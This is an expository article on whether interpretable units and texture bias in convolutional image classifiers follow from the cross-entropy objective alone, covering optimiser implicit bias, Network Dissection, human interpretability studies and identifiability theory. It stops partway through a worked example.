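# Whether interpretable features and texture bias come from the training objective alone

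## What "the training objective alone" can mean

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "bus" or "waterfall". Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the layer below and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's probabilities fit the correct labels.

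Researchers have observed two things in such networks that nobody wrote into the loss. First, some single units come to detect things that people can name, such as dogs or aeroplanes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) counted these units in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. Second, when the shape and surface of a pictured object conflict, networks trained on ImageNet (1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes) tend to go by the surface. Given a picture of a knife with the skin of an elephant, they tend to answer "elephant" where people answer "knife". Geirhos and co-workers reported this result, and Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) set out to explain it in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

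Whether interpretable features and texture bias come from the training objective alone depends on what else goes into training, and on how much of that "alone" is meant to exclude. The loss can seem to explain both because training does nothing but lower it.

### The ingredients of a training run

The *training objective* is the formula that training minimises or maximises. Its value is an average over the *data*, so it can't be computed without them. The data include any *augmentation*, which means random changes to the training images, such as cropping or recolouring, that keep the label the same. The *architecture* is the arrangement of layers and units, which limits the functions the network can compute and makes some easier to learn than others.

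The *optimiser* is the rule for updating the weights using the gradient of the loss. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples. Adam, another common optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones.

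*Explicit regularisation* is a penalty or constraint that someone adds to training on purpose. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. Dropout switches off a random subset of a layer's units at each step.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) classes data augmentation as explicit regularisation, along with weight decay and dropout, while *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) argues that it should not be classed this way. For questions about shape and texture, it makes more sense to count augmentation as data because, unlike weight decay, it changes which cues in the training images predict the label. A tight random crop, for example, can cut away most of an object's outline and leave its surface intact.

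### Cross-entropy and what it leaves open

The usual objective for classifiers is cross-entropy. Suppose there are $N$ training images $x_n$ with correct labels $y_n$, and the network gives image $x$ a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp f_{y_n}(x_n)}{\sum_{k} \exp f_k(x_n)}$$

The fraction converts the scores into a probability for the correct label, and the loss on one image is minus the logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.11 when the probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The total loss approaches zero only if the probability of the correct label approaches one on every training image.

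The loss formula has no term for what any internal unit does, or for shape or texture. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to the training images have the same loss, even if they differ in other ways.

Two networks can compute the same function with different internals. If we rotate a layer's activity vector $h$ to $Qh$ and have the next layer first undo the rotation, the output for every possible image stays the same, but each unit now carries a mixture of what several units carried before. Cross-entropy therefore cannot favour the unmixed version. Under stronger assumptions, it does constrain the internals. Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that if the labels depend on some underlying factors in a suitably simple way and the layer is wide enough, the part of the layer that the classifier reads recovers those factors up to a linear mixture. To get one factor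 per unit, they need further constraints, including a pressure towards small activity.

Networks can also compute different functions that agree on the training images. For example, suppose two numbers describe each picture: $s$ is how strongly its outline points to class A rather than class B, and $t$ is how strongly its surface does. The training set has one picture of class A, with $(s,t)=(1,3)$, and one of class B, with $(s,t)=(-1,-3)$. Either number alone distinguishes the classes. A linear classifier computes $as+bt$ and outputs A if the result is positive. With two classes, cross-entropy reduces to the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the score in favour of the correct class. Here are four choices of weights that give $m=10$ on both training pictures, and how each classifies a new picture whose outline points to A ($s=2$) and whose surface points weakly to B ($t=-1$).

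| Weights $(a,b)$ | Loss per training picture | Score on the new picture | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0.000045 | 20 | A, by outline |
| (2.5, 2.5) | 0.000045 | 2.5 | A, by outline |
| (1, 3) | 0.000045 | −1 | B, by surface |
| (0, 3.33) | 0.000045 | −3.33 | B, by surface |

The loss is identical in all four rows, so its value does not determine the answer on the new picture.

Real networks have far more of this freedom than two weights allow. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained standard networks on the result. An Inception network (a convolutional design from Google) still reached 100% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A network that can memorise arbitrary labels can also fit the true labels in many ways, only some of which involve dog detectors or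 a reliance on fur.

### Implicit bias

Training still ends at one set of weights. The *implicit bias* of a training procedure is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, when no penalty favors the ones it reaches.

The standard example is a theorem of Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They consider a linear classifier, data that some linear boundary separates perfectly, and the logistic loss with no regularisation. No finite weights minimise this loss, because scaling up a classifier that is already right on every example always lowers it further. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction affects the answers. The theorem gives the direction. After $t$ steps of gradient descent the weights are

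$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ such that } \ y_n w^\top x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n,$$

with labels $y_n=\pm1$ and a remainder $\rho(t)$ that becomes negligible next to the first term. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training example.

This happens because of the tail of the loss, where an example with a large score $m$ in favour of its correct class contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-m}$. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest scores dominate the gradient, and the weights turn into a sum of those examples with positive coefficients, which is the condition that characterises the maximum-margin solution. The result holds from any starting point and for any sufficiently small step size, and a version covers cross-entropy with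 many classes.

Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. The distance to it shrinks only like $1/\log t$ on almost all data sets, while the loss falls like $1/t$. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and its error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. This fits the theorem but does not follow from it, because they prove only special cases for deep networks, such as training a single layer while the others stay fixed.

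These results depend on both the loss and the optimiser. The loss's exponential tail matters because Soudry and colleagues cite follow-up work in which losses with polynomial or heavier tails did not lead to the maximum margin. The toy data show that the optimiser matters too. Gradient descent from zero weights always moves along $(1,3)$, because the surface number is three times the outline number in both training pictures, so it ends up in the direction of the third row of the table. Adam rescales the two steps to the same size and goes in the direction of the second row. Coordinate descent, which at each step changes only the weight with the steepest slope, never changes the outline weight and goes in the direction of the fourth row. So with the same data, architecture and loss, gradient descent classifies the new picture by surface, while Adam classifies it by outline.

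The general theorems agree with the toy example. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam, like gradient descent, maximises a margin in the linear case, but Adam's margin measures the size of the weights by the largest single weight, while gradient descent's uses the sum of squares. In an experiment in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), computing Adam's steps from one example at a time moved the solution away from Adam's usual margin and closer to gradient descent's. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, show that the learning-rate schedule also matters. With a constant learning rate and a linear network of more than two layers, Adam maximises no fixed margin of the usual kind, and the direction in which the weights settle depends on where they started.

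A margin in the space of weights does not show which parts of an image a deep network relies on, and Soudry and colleagues note that nobody yet knew how to translate one into the other in general. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines features more directly, using a two-layer network and artificial data in which two input dimensions carry information about the label. One class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, so the best boundary is bent. Under gradient descent, all the units lined up with the first dimension and the boundary was straight, whereas under Adam the units pointed in three directions and the network used both dimensions. The accompanying proofs cover a simplified setting (unlimited data, a linear loss, Adam without its running averages), but they make no assumption about the direction of the starting weights. Only the optimiser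 differs, so the loss alone did not determine which features this network used.

### Three claims inside one word

An effect can come from "the objective alone" only in the sense that it persists when the other parts of training change, because a loss can't be computed without data or reduced without an optimiser. This splits into three claims.

- **The effect appears with no added regulariser.** The test is to train with weight decay, dropout and every other penalty switched off. A pass still leaves the implicit bias in place, because there is no way to train without some optimiser.
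- **The effect appears whatever the data.** In its strongest form this is hopeless for texture bias: if texture carried no information about the labels, a classifier would have no reason to learn it. The version worth testing is whether the effect holds across a reasonable range of image collections and augmentations.
- **The effect appears whatever the architecture and optimiser.** The toy example is a warning here, but two training pictures and two weights prove nothing about ImageNet, and the answer has to come from experiments on real networks.

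An effect can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it might persist without weight decay but disappear when the image cropping changes. Passing all three would still not show that cross-entropy in particular is responsible, because quite different objectives might produce the same effect. Testing that requires changing the objective while holding everything else fixed.

The claim about regularisers is not settled, because the ordinary network already has some. The recipe in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the widely used ResNet architecture, includes a weight decay of 0.0001, random crops at random scales, horizontal flips and colour augmentation. It also includes batch normalisation, a rescaling of each layer's activity that sits somewhere between architecture and regularisation. It leaves out dropout, but the baseline network in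 Zhou and colleagues' study of training conditions included it. Hermann and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001 for several of their networks, and found that weight decay strength, learning rate and the standard random crop are all associated with differences in how often a network answers by shape.

A penalty that barely changes accuracy could still change what single units respond to. Zhang and colleagues switched random cropping and weight decay on and off for an Inception network with the true CIFAR-10 labels, and training accuracy was 100% in all four combinations. Weight decay changed test accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, while cropping changed it by three or more. From this and similar runs, they concluded that networks can generalise well without explicit regularisation. But the four rows of the toy table also have equal accuracy on the training pictures, and two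 of them ignore a cue entirely. To find out whether a penalty changes what units respond to, one has to look at the units of a network trained without it.

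## Object detectors inside image classifiers

Researchers need a way to tell what a single unit responds to before they can test whether a change in training alters it. At first they relied on people's judgments. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compares two convolutional networks with the same architecture. One was trained to name the main object in 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs from Places, a collection of scenes, into 205 categories such as bedroom or art gallery. The Places labels name only the scene, so a photograph of a bedroom has no label for the bed.

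The researchers chose scenes because the parts of a scene have names. A network that recognises faces could rely on eyes and mouths, or on unnamed patches that cut across both, and either might work equally well. The parts of a bedroom are a bed, a lamp, walls and a window, so it is easier to tell whether a network has found them.

As a first check, they took images that the scene network classified correctly and repeatedly deleted the segment whose removal least lowered the score for the correct class, until the network got the answer wrong. The bed remained in 87% of bedroom images, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. The bookcase remained in 96% of bookstore images.

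This shows that the output depends on objects, but not that any single unit detects one. To test individual units, the researchers covered small patches of each image in about 5,000 different positions and recorded how much a unit's activity changed, which showed them the region it responded to. Crowd workers then looked at the 60 regions that activated each unit most strongly, named what they had in common, and marked the ones that didn't fit. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their regions.

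The last convolutional stage has 256 units. In the scene network, 141 of them detected objects, including 15 for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for different types of lamp. The ImageNet network had fewer object detectors, although it was trained on object labels. Fifteen of its units detected dogs, which fits the large number of animal classes in ImageNet.

Zhou and colleagues tested two explanations for why the units detect these objects and not others. The first was that the number of units for an object depends on how common the object is in the photographs. Across object classes, the correlation between the two was 0.54. The second was that the number depends on how useful the object is for telling scenes apart, which the researchers measured by counting the scene categories for which that object was the best single clue. This correlation was 0.84. The second explanation fits training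 on labels, since detecting an object lowers the loss only if the object helps to separate the labels. If it is right, the result depends on the photographs and labels as much as on the loss.

### Network Dissection

Asking people about every unit is slow, so *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming. The procedure treats each unit as a tool for outlining things in pictures and compares the unit's outlines with known ones. Zhou and colleagues applied the same procedure to more networks in a longer 2017 study.

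The known outlines come from Broden, a data set that merges five collections of labelled images. It has 1,197 concepts in six categories: objects, scenes, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. The category counts total 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover whole images. A pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" at once.

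The procedure runs every Broden image through the network and records the activity of unit $k$ at every position. It then sets a threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the data set. A unit's activity map is coarser than the image, so the next step stretches the map to the image's size and keeps the pixels at or above the threshold. Call this region $M_k(x)$ for image $x$, and let $L_c(x)$ be the region labelled with concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

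$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The bars denote pixel counts, and the sums run over the images that have at least one label from the same category as $c$. The score is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and a unit that passes for several concepts is assigned only the highest-scoring one. A layer's overall score is its number of *unique detectors*, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects, so fifteen dog units add only one to the count.

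As a made-up example, suppose the images have a million pixels in total, so the unit's region covers about 5,000 of them. Lamps cover 8,000 pixels, and 1,000 pixels lie in both regions. The union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,000 = 12,000 pixels, and the IoU is 1,000/12,000, or 0.083. This unit counts as a lamp detector, even though four fifths of its region is not lamp and it misses seven eighths of the lamp pixels. An overlap of 500 pixels would put it exactly at the cut-off.

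That is a low bar for calling a unit a "detector", but it is well above chance. The same number of pixels scattered at random would share about 40 pixels with the lamps, for an IoU of 0.003. The fixed 0.5% also limits the score for large things. If sky covered 200,000 of the million pixels, a unit whose whole region lay on sky would score only 0.025 and fail.

Zhou and colleagues found that changing the IoU cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. Changing the 0.5% activation threshold matters more for what the labels mean. For example, one unit that matches paintings at 0.5% and another that matches horses both match the colour brown best at a looser threshold. The detector counts are therefore more reliable for comparing networks than for deciding what a single unit detects.

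Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. For AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, they considered only units that people could describe consistently. In the last convolutional layer, conv5, 194 of 256 units met this criterion. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of those units and a human-written description for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden's colours and textures cover little of what first-layer units respond to.

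A unit can also fail because its concept is missing from Broden ("the corner of a room") or is narrower than any Broden label (the leg of a wooden stool). The procedure misses concepts that a group of units represents together. A low count therefore means only that few single units match Broden's concepts, and the network may still represent those concepts.

### Rotating a layer

Earlier work found that random mixtures of units look just as meaningful as single units. If that were true in general, interpretable units would be unremarkable, because any direction in a layer's activity would seem meaningful. Alternatively, training may favor particular axes, so that single units match concepts better than mixtures do.

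Bau and colleagues tested this on conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places. They multiplied the layer's 256 activities by a random rotation matrix $Q$, so that each new "unit" was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. When they ran the dissection again, the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. The count fell steadily as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a version of Places with 365 scene classes, and the count dropped in both.

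The rotation does not reduce accuracy, since the layer above can undo it. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training can compensate for the rotation when nobody undoes it by hand. They took an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy on Places365, froze it up to the pooling step after conv5, and retrained the three layers above from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the ordinary layer and 51.7% with the rotated one.

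Two networks can therefore give the same answer to every image while one has five times as many unique detectors as the other. Neither accuracy nor cross-entropy determines whether single units are interpretable, so something else in training must have set the axes.

The rotation test doesn't identify what aligned interpretable features with individual units. AlexNet's nonlinearity sets negative values to zero separately in each unit, and a rotated layer generally has negative values, so ordinary training could never have produced the rotated network. The architecture may have excluded it regardless of the optimiser. This would fit Zhou and Klindt's theorem, which gets one factor per unit only with constraints beyond the loss.

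### Different photographs and different tasks

Among networks trained with cross-entropy on labels, Zhou and colleagues found more unique detectors in those trained on Places than in those trained on ImageNet. They suggested, as they had in 2014, that this is because a scene contains several objects, so it helps to detect many of them.

Switching the training data partway gives the clearest evidence that the data matter. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on Places. Of the 256 conv5 units, 139 kept detecting the same concept. Of the others, one that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scene classes such as pasture and corral. When the network was trained on Places first and then ImageNet, 135 units kept their concept, and several of the others became dog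 detectors.

Units that changed in the move to Places often switched to a concept similar to their old one. Of the 117 that changed, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour. What a unit ends up detecting therefore depends on what it detected before, as well as on the current data and loss.

These comparisons all use human labels. Bau and colleagues also dissected AlexNet-type networks trained on *self-supervised* objectives, whose targets come from the images, video or sound. For example, one network reorders shuffled image pieces, and another predicts the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors, and none had as many unique detectors as the network trained on Places365.

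The task also affected which detectors appeared. The network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, but its input has no colour. The sound and puzzle networks had some detectors for objects and parts. Bau and colleagues hypothesise that units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task, such as people and cars for predicting sounds, while texture may be enough for colouring a picture. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the counts, and the self-supervised networks differ in their training images as well as their objectives.

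Training on captions seems to work more like training on labels. Zhou and colleagues trained a small ResNet from scratch to write captions for the photographs in COCO, a collection with five captions per image, and many object detectors emerged in its last convolutional layer. They take this as a sign that captions carry information about objects. The architecture and the photographs differ from those in the other experiments, so the number of detectors doesn't show whether captions are better or worse than labels at producing them.

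Object units can form without human annotation, however. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined individual units in a generative adversarial network, which learns without labels to produce realistic pictures from random numbers. In a network trained on photographs of kitchens, one middle layer had 19 units that matched objects such as ovens and chairs, and 41 that matched parts of objects. In a similar network trained on churches, switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed about half of the tree pixels from the generated pictures.

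This counts against the view that class labels create object detectors, and fits more easily with the view that object detectors form when the task requires objects. Making realistic pictures is such a task, because a kitchen with half an oven doesn't look real. The 2020 study uses a looser activation threshold (the top 1%) and 1,825 concepts, so its counts are not comparable with the 2017 counts.

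The same study also tested whether a classifier uses its detectors. It dissected VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, trained on Places365. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes. One unit responded to aeroplanes, although the training labels included only places, such as "airfield" and "runway". A threshold on this unit's activity separated ImageNet's aeroplane classes from its other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

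Bau and colleagues set units to zero to find out which ones mattered, testing how well the network still separated one scene class from all the others. For ski resorts, the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

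Units important for many classes also matched their concepts better than units important for one class or none. A detector for snow or trees is useful for several scenes, so a network with limited width may gain from having one. The finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that minimizing the loss on varied labels could lead a network to form interpretable units.

### Dropout, batch normalisation and random starts

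Zhou and colleagues also changed the training procedure while keeping the data and the loss the same. Their baseline, an AlexNet trained on the 205 scene classes with dropout in its upper layers, reached 50.0% accuracy.

Without dropout, accuracy was 49.2%, and conv5 had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. A regulariser that adds less than one percentage point of accuracy can therefore change what units respond to. But object detectors don't require dropout, because some appear without it. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the shift. They also didn't train a version without weight decay, so the experiment doesn't show whether object detectors appear without any regulariser.

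Adding batch normalisation raised accuracy slightly, to 50.5%, and greatly reduced the number of detectors. The researchers suspect that batch normalisation evens out the scale of the units' activities, which makes it easy for training to rotate a layer's axes. If so, training might gradually rotate the axes, as the random matrix $Q$ does in one step. They did not test this directly.

The comparison of architectures makes the batch normalisation result harder to interpret. ResNet and DenseNet, which both use batch normalisation, had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But ResNet and DenseNet are also much deeper, and the count tends to be higher for layers with many units. VGG had the most unique detectors per unit, and its original design has no batch normalisation.

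Widening a layer can by itself increase the number of unique detectors. Increasing the conv5 units in a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 produced many more unique detectors at about the same accuracy, but using 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet either can't separate more concepts or wouldn't classify scenes better if it did.

Three more baseline networks, trained from different random starting weights, had similar numbers of detectors, so the starting weights have little effect on how many appear. None of the variants changed the optimiser, so these experiments can't show whether Adam, for example, would have produced the same units as stochastic gradient descent.

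### Newer networks and human ratings

Most of these results come from AlexNet, and the dissection studies all rely on a fixed list of concepts. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, did not use a list and measured whether people could predict what a unit does. Participants saw some images that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it more, a task where guessing is right 50% of the time.

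The study covered 767 units in nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were CLIP models, which learn to match images with their captions, and these had trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. With natural images as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

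This can be consistent with Network Dissection, in which ResNet had far more detectors than GoogLeNet, because the two studies measure different things. A large layer can cover more concepts without its average unit becoming any easier to understand.

Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test images in the standard task came from the extremes of a unit's activity. When the test images were slightly less extreme, performance dropped sharply for both an ordinary ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50. People had learned what the images that activate a unit most strongly look like, but much less about what the unit does in general.

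A year later Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two images look. The program compares each test image's similarity to the strongly activating examples with its similarity to the weakly activating ones. The resulting scores correlate at 0.80 with human scores for single units, about as high as the noise in the human scores allows.

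Across more than 70 million units in 835 networks, more accurate networks had less interpretable units on average by this measure. Units also tended to become less interpretable as accuracy rose during training. This is evidence against the idea that lowering the loss is enough to make units interpretable. However, the score may partly reflect how simple a unit's feature is. A unit that responds to a plain colour is easier to match across images than one that responds to aeroplanes from every angle, but Network Dissection would still count the aeroplane unit as a detector.

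Another flaw in the two-choice task is that people can score above chance without strongly activating examples. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced those examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which give almost no information about what the unit responds to. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. (ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them all together instead of applying local filters.) ResNet-50 scored higher in the 2023 study, 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 was further above its baseline, by about 26 points to 23.

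Colin and colleagues used two other tasks, in which people either clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to be active or described the feature in their own words. The features came from *sparse autoencoders* rather than single units. Sparse autoencoders are extra networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The study compared two classifiers trained on labels with four networks trained on other objectives. Of these four, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with captions. The table gives the click score, for which chance is 50, and how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed.

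| Network | Training signal | Click score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |

The label-trained ViT-B scored higher on both measures than the other four networks of the same size. People's confidence was a poor guide to these scores, since they felt surest about DINOv2, which came last on both. The best predictor of the click score was how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the image. DINOv3, whose objective explicitly encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2. These correlations are tentative because they come from only six networks. The networks also learned from different images, so the study can't separate the effect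 of the objective from that of the data.

The autoencoders add a sparsity constraint, allowing only 38 dictionary directions to be active at a time. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, a 2025 study of networks trained on images and text, gave its highest scores for features with a single meaning to two methods that enforce sparsity, one of them sparse autoencoders. People may therefore be able to interpret features in a modern network even when its single units remain hard to interpret.

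Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed the difference in data by training CLIP and DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) on the same images with the same architecture, so only the objective differed. The two reached similar accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP's representation captured object categories and written text, while DINO's responded more to colours and styles. This resembles the earlier split between object detectors in networks trained on captions and texture detectors in self-supervised networks. But Liu and colleagues analysed each network's whole representation, so their result doesn't show whether single units differ in the same way.

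## What the classification loss guarantees about features

Dissecting a trained network shows which units it has, but not which features the loss required it to learn. *Identifiability* theory addresses that question mathematically, by assuming that hidden quantities, called *factors*, generate every image and deriving what a network with the lowest possible cross-entropy must represent about them.

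Suppose a photograph depends on $n$ factors $z=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$, such as the amounts of snow and trees in it. An unknown function $g$ turns the factors into an image $x=g(z)$, and different factors always give different images. The probability of each label depends on the factors through

$$p(y\mid z)=\mathrm{softmax}(W^*z)$$

where $W^*$ has one row of weights per label, and softmax converts scores into probabilities by the same fraction that appears in cross-entropy. The network receives only images and labels. Its layers up to the last hidden one compute $f(x)$, so its activity as a function of the factors is $h(z)=f(g(z))$. A final matrix $U$, the *readout*, turns this activity into predicted probabilities $q(y\mid z)=\mathrm{softmax}(Uh(z))$.

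With unlimited data, the average cross-entropy equals a constant, which reflects how uncertain the labels are, plus a term that is zero only if $q$ and $p$ agree. If the network is flexible enough to make them agree, every minimiser of the loss does so. Dividing the probability of label $a$ by that of label $b$ and taking logarithms cancels the softmax denominators:

$$(u_a-u_b)\cdot h(z)=(w^*_a-w^*_b)\cdot z$$

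Here $u_a$ and $w^*_a$ are the rows of $U$ and $W^*$ for label $a$. Each pair of labels gives one such equation, and the right-hand side is linear in $z$. If the pairs cover enough directions, $h$ has to be linear too, even though $g$ and $f$ are both highly nonlinear. The network then recovers the factors up to a linear mixture, which is called *linear identifiability*.

### Classes as clusters

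Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, derive the softmax form from an assumption about the images. They assume that the factors lie on a unit sphere in $d$ dimensions and that each class $c$ has a direction $v_c$. The factors of images in that class scatter around $v_c$ with density proportional to $e^{\kappa\, v_c\cdot z}$. This is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped onto a sphere, and a larger $\kappa$ means a tighter cluster. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives label probabilities of $\mathrm{softmax}(\kappa\, v_c\cdot z)$. The theorem also requires at least $d+1$ classes whose directions spread into every dimension. Under these assumptions, $h$ is linear for every global minimiser.

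The labels don't have to mean anything to people. Reizinger and colleagues prove the same result for a self-supervised task that gives each training image and its augmented copies their own label. At the minimum of the loss, two images from the same cluster have identical readout weights even though their labels differ, so the proof relies on the clusters in the data.

To test the theorem, they generated factors from the assumed distribution, passed them through an invertible network to make artificial data, and trained a classifier on it. They then measured how much of the variance in the true factors a linear function of the classifier's activity could explain. With five factors, 100 classes and $\kappa=10$, it explained 99.8%. This fell to 82.1% with twenty factors, and to 65.5% with five factors in much tighter clusters ($\kappa=50$). Both settings satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so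 the shortfall must come from limited data or imperfect training. The linear function explained more than this in some settings that violate the assumptions, with 99.6% for normally distributed factors and 85.4% for factors with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails.

Reizinger and colleagues also used DisLib, a benchmark of simple images whose factors are known. They trained networks only to name an object's category, then fit linear models to predict its other factors from the last hidden layer. For object size in one data set, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.99 with a ResNet-18, compared with 0.21 from raw pixels. For horizontal position in a set of real photographs, it was 0.83, compared with 0.14.

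These results go beyond what the theorem guarantees. The dSprites data set, for example, contains only three shapes. The differences between three rows of $W^*$ span at most two dimensions, so the loss can force the network to represent at most two combinations of factors. Yet a linear function of the ResNet's activity predicted horizontal position, which does not affect which shape a picture contains, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.92 from raw pixels. The architecture may have preserved this information without the loss requiring it. Comparing against an untrained ResNet would help settle this, but the only baseline in this test was raw pixels.

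Their ImageNet experiment did include untrained networks. It used people's yes-or-no annotations of properties such as shape, texture and brightness. Linear decoders applied to a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet labels, predicted most of the annotations above chance. Some annotations, such as whether an image was unusually dark or bright, were also predictable from pixels or untrained networks, so training does not explain why those were predictable. Shape was among the properties the decoders could predict, so a network may carry information about shape even if it tends to classify images by texture.

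### Wide and narrow layers

Zhou and Klindt start from the softmax form and ask how the width of the layer matters. Let $m$ be the number of units and $n'$ the number of independent directions in factor space that affect the label. Formally, $n'$ is the rank of $W^*$ after subtracting its average row, since adding the same amount to every score changes no probability. If $m\ge n'$, every global minimiser satisfies

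$$h(z)=Az+\nu(z),\qquad UA=W^*,\qquad U\nu(z)=0$$

The matrix $A$ has rank $n'$, so $Az$ keeps all the information about the factors that matters for the label. The readout does not depend on the rest of the activity, $\nu(z)$, so $\nu(z)$ can be any function of the factors, however irregular, without changing the loss.

In real classifiers this remainder can be large. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so $n'$ is at most 999. The layer is wide enough for any $W^*$, but the loss leaves at least 1,049 dimensions of its activity unconstrained. A single unit's response is generally the sum of a constrained part and an unconstrained part, so even a network that minimises the loss perfectly could have units that are hard to interpret.

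If $m<n'$, the best encoder is nonlinear except in special cases. A linear encoder with too few units maps some non-zero combinations of factors to zero activity. The network then gives every label the same probability, although the true probabilities differ. Changing the activity only near those combinations would lower the loss, unless the readout did not depend on the activity, in which case some other linear encoder would do better.

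Zhou and Klindt set $n'=8$ and compared linear encoders with small nonlinear networks at widths from 2 to 10. At every width below 8 units, the nonlinear encoder matched the true label probabilities more closely. From 8 units upwards, both matched them almost perfectly. A vision transformer whose last layer has 768 units could be narrower than the corresponding threshold for ImageNet, depending on how many independent directions the labels involve.

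### Two factors rotated by 45 degrees

A network can recover factors linearly without giving each factor its own unit. Suppose there are two nonnegative factors, snow $z_1$ and trees $z_2$, and three equally common scene labels. Within each label, both factors follow exponential distributions, so small amounts are common and large amounts are rare. An exponential distribution with average $r$ has density $\frac{1}{r}e^{-z/r}$. If the two averages, $r_1$ and $r_2$, multiply to 1 for every label, the fractions in front of the exponentials cancel, and Bayes' rule gives each label the score $-z_1/r_1-z_2/r_2$.

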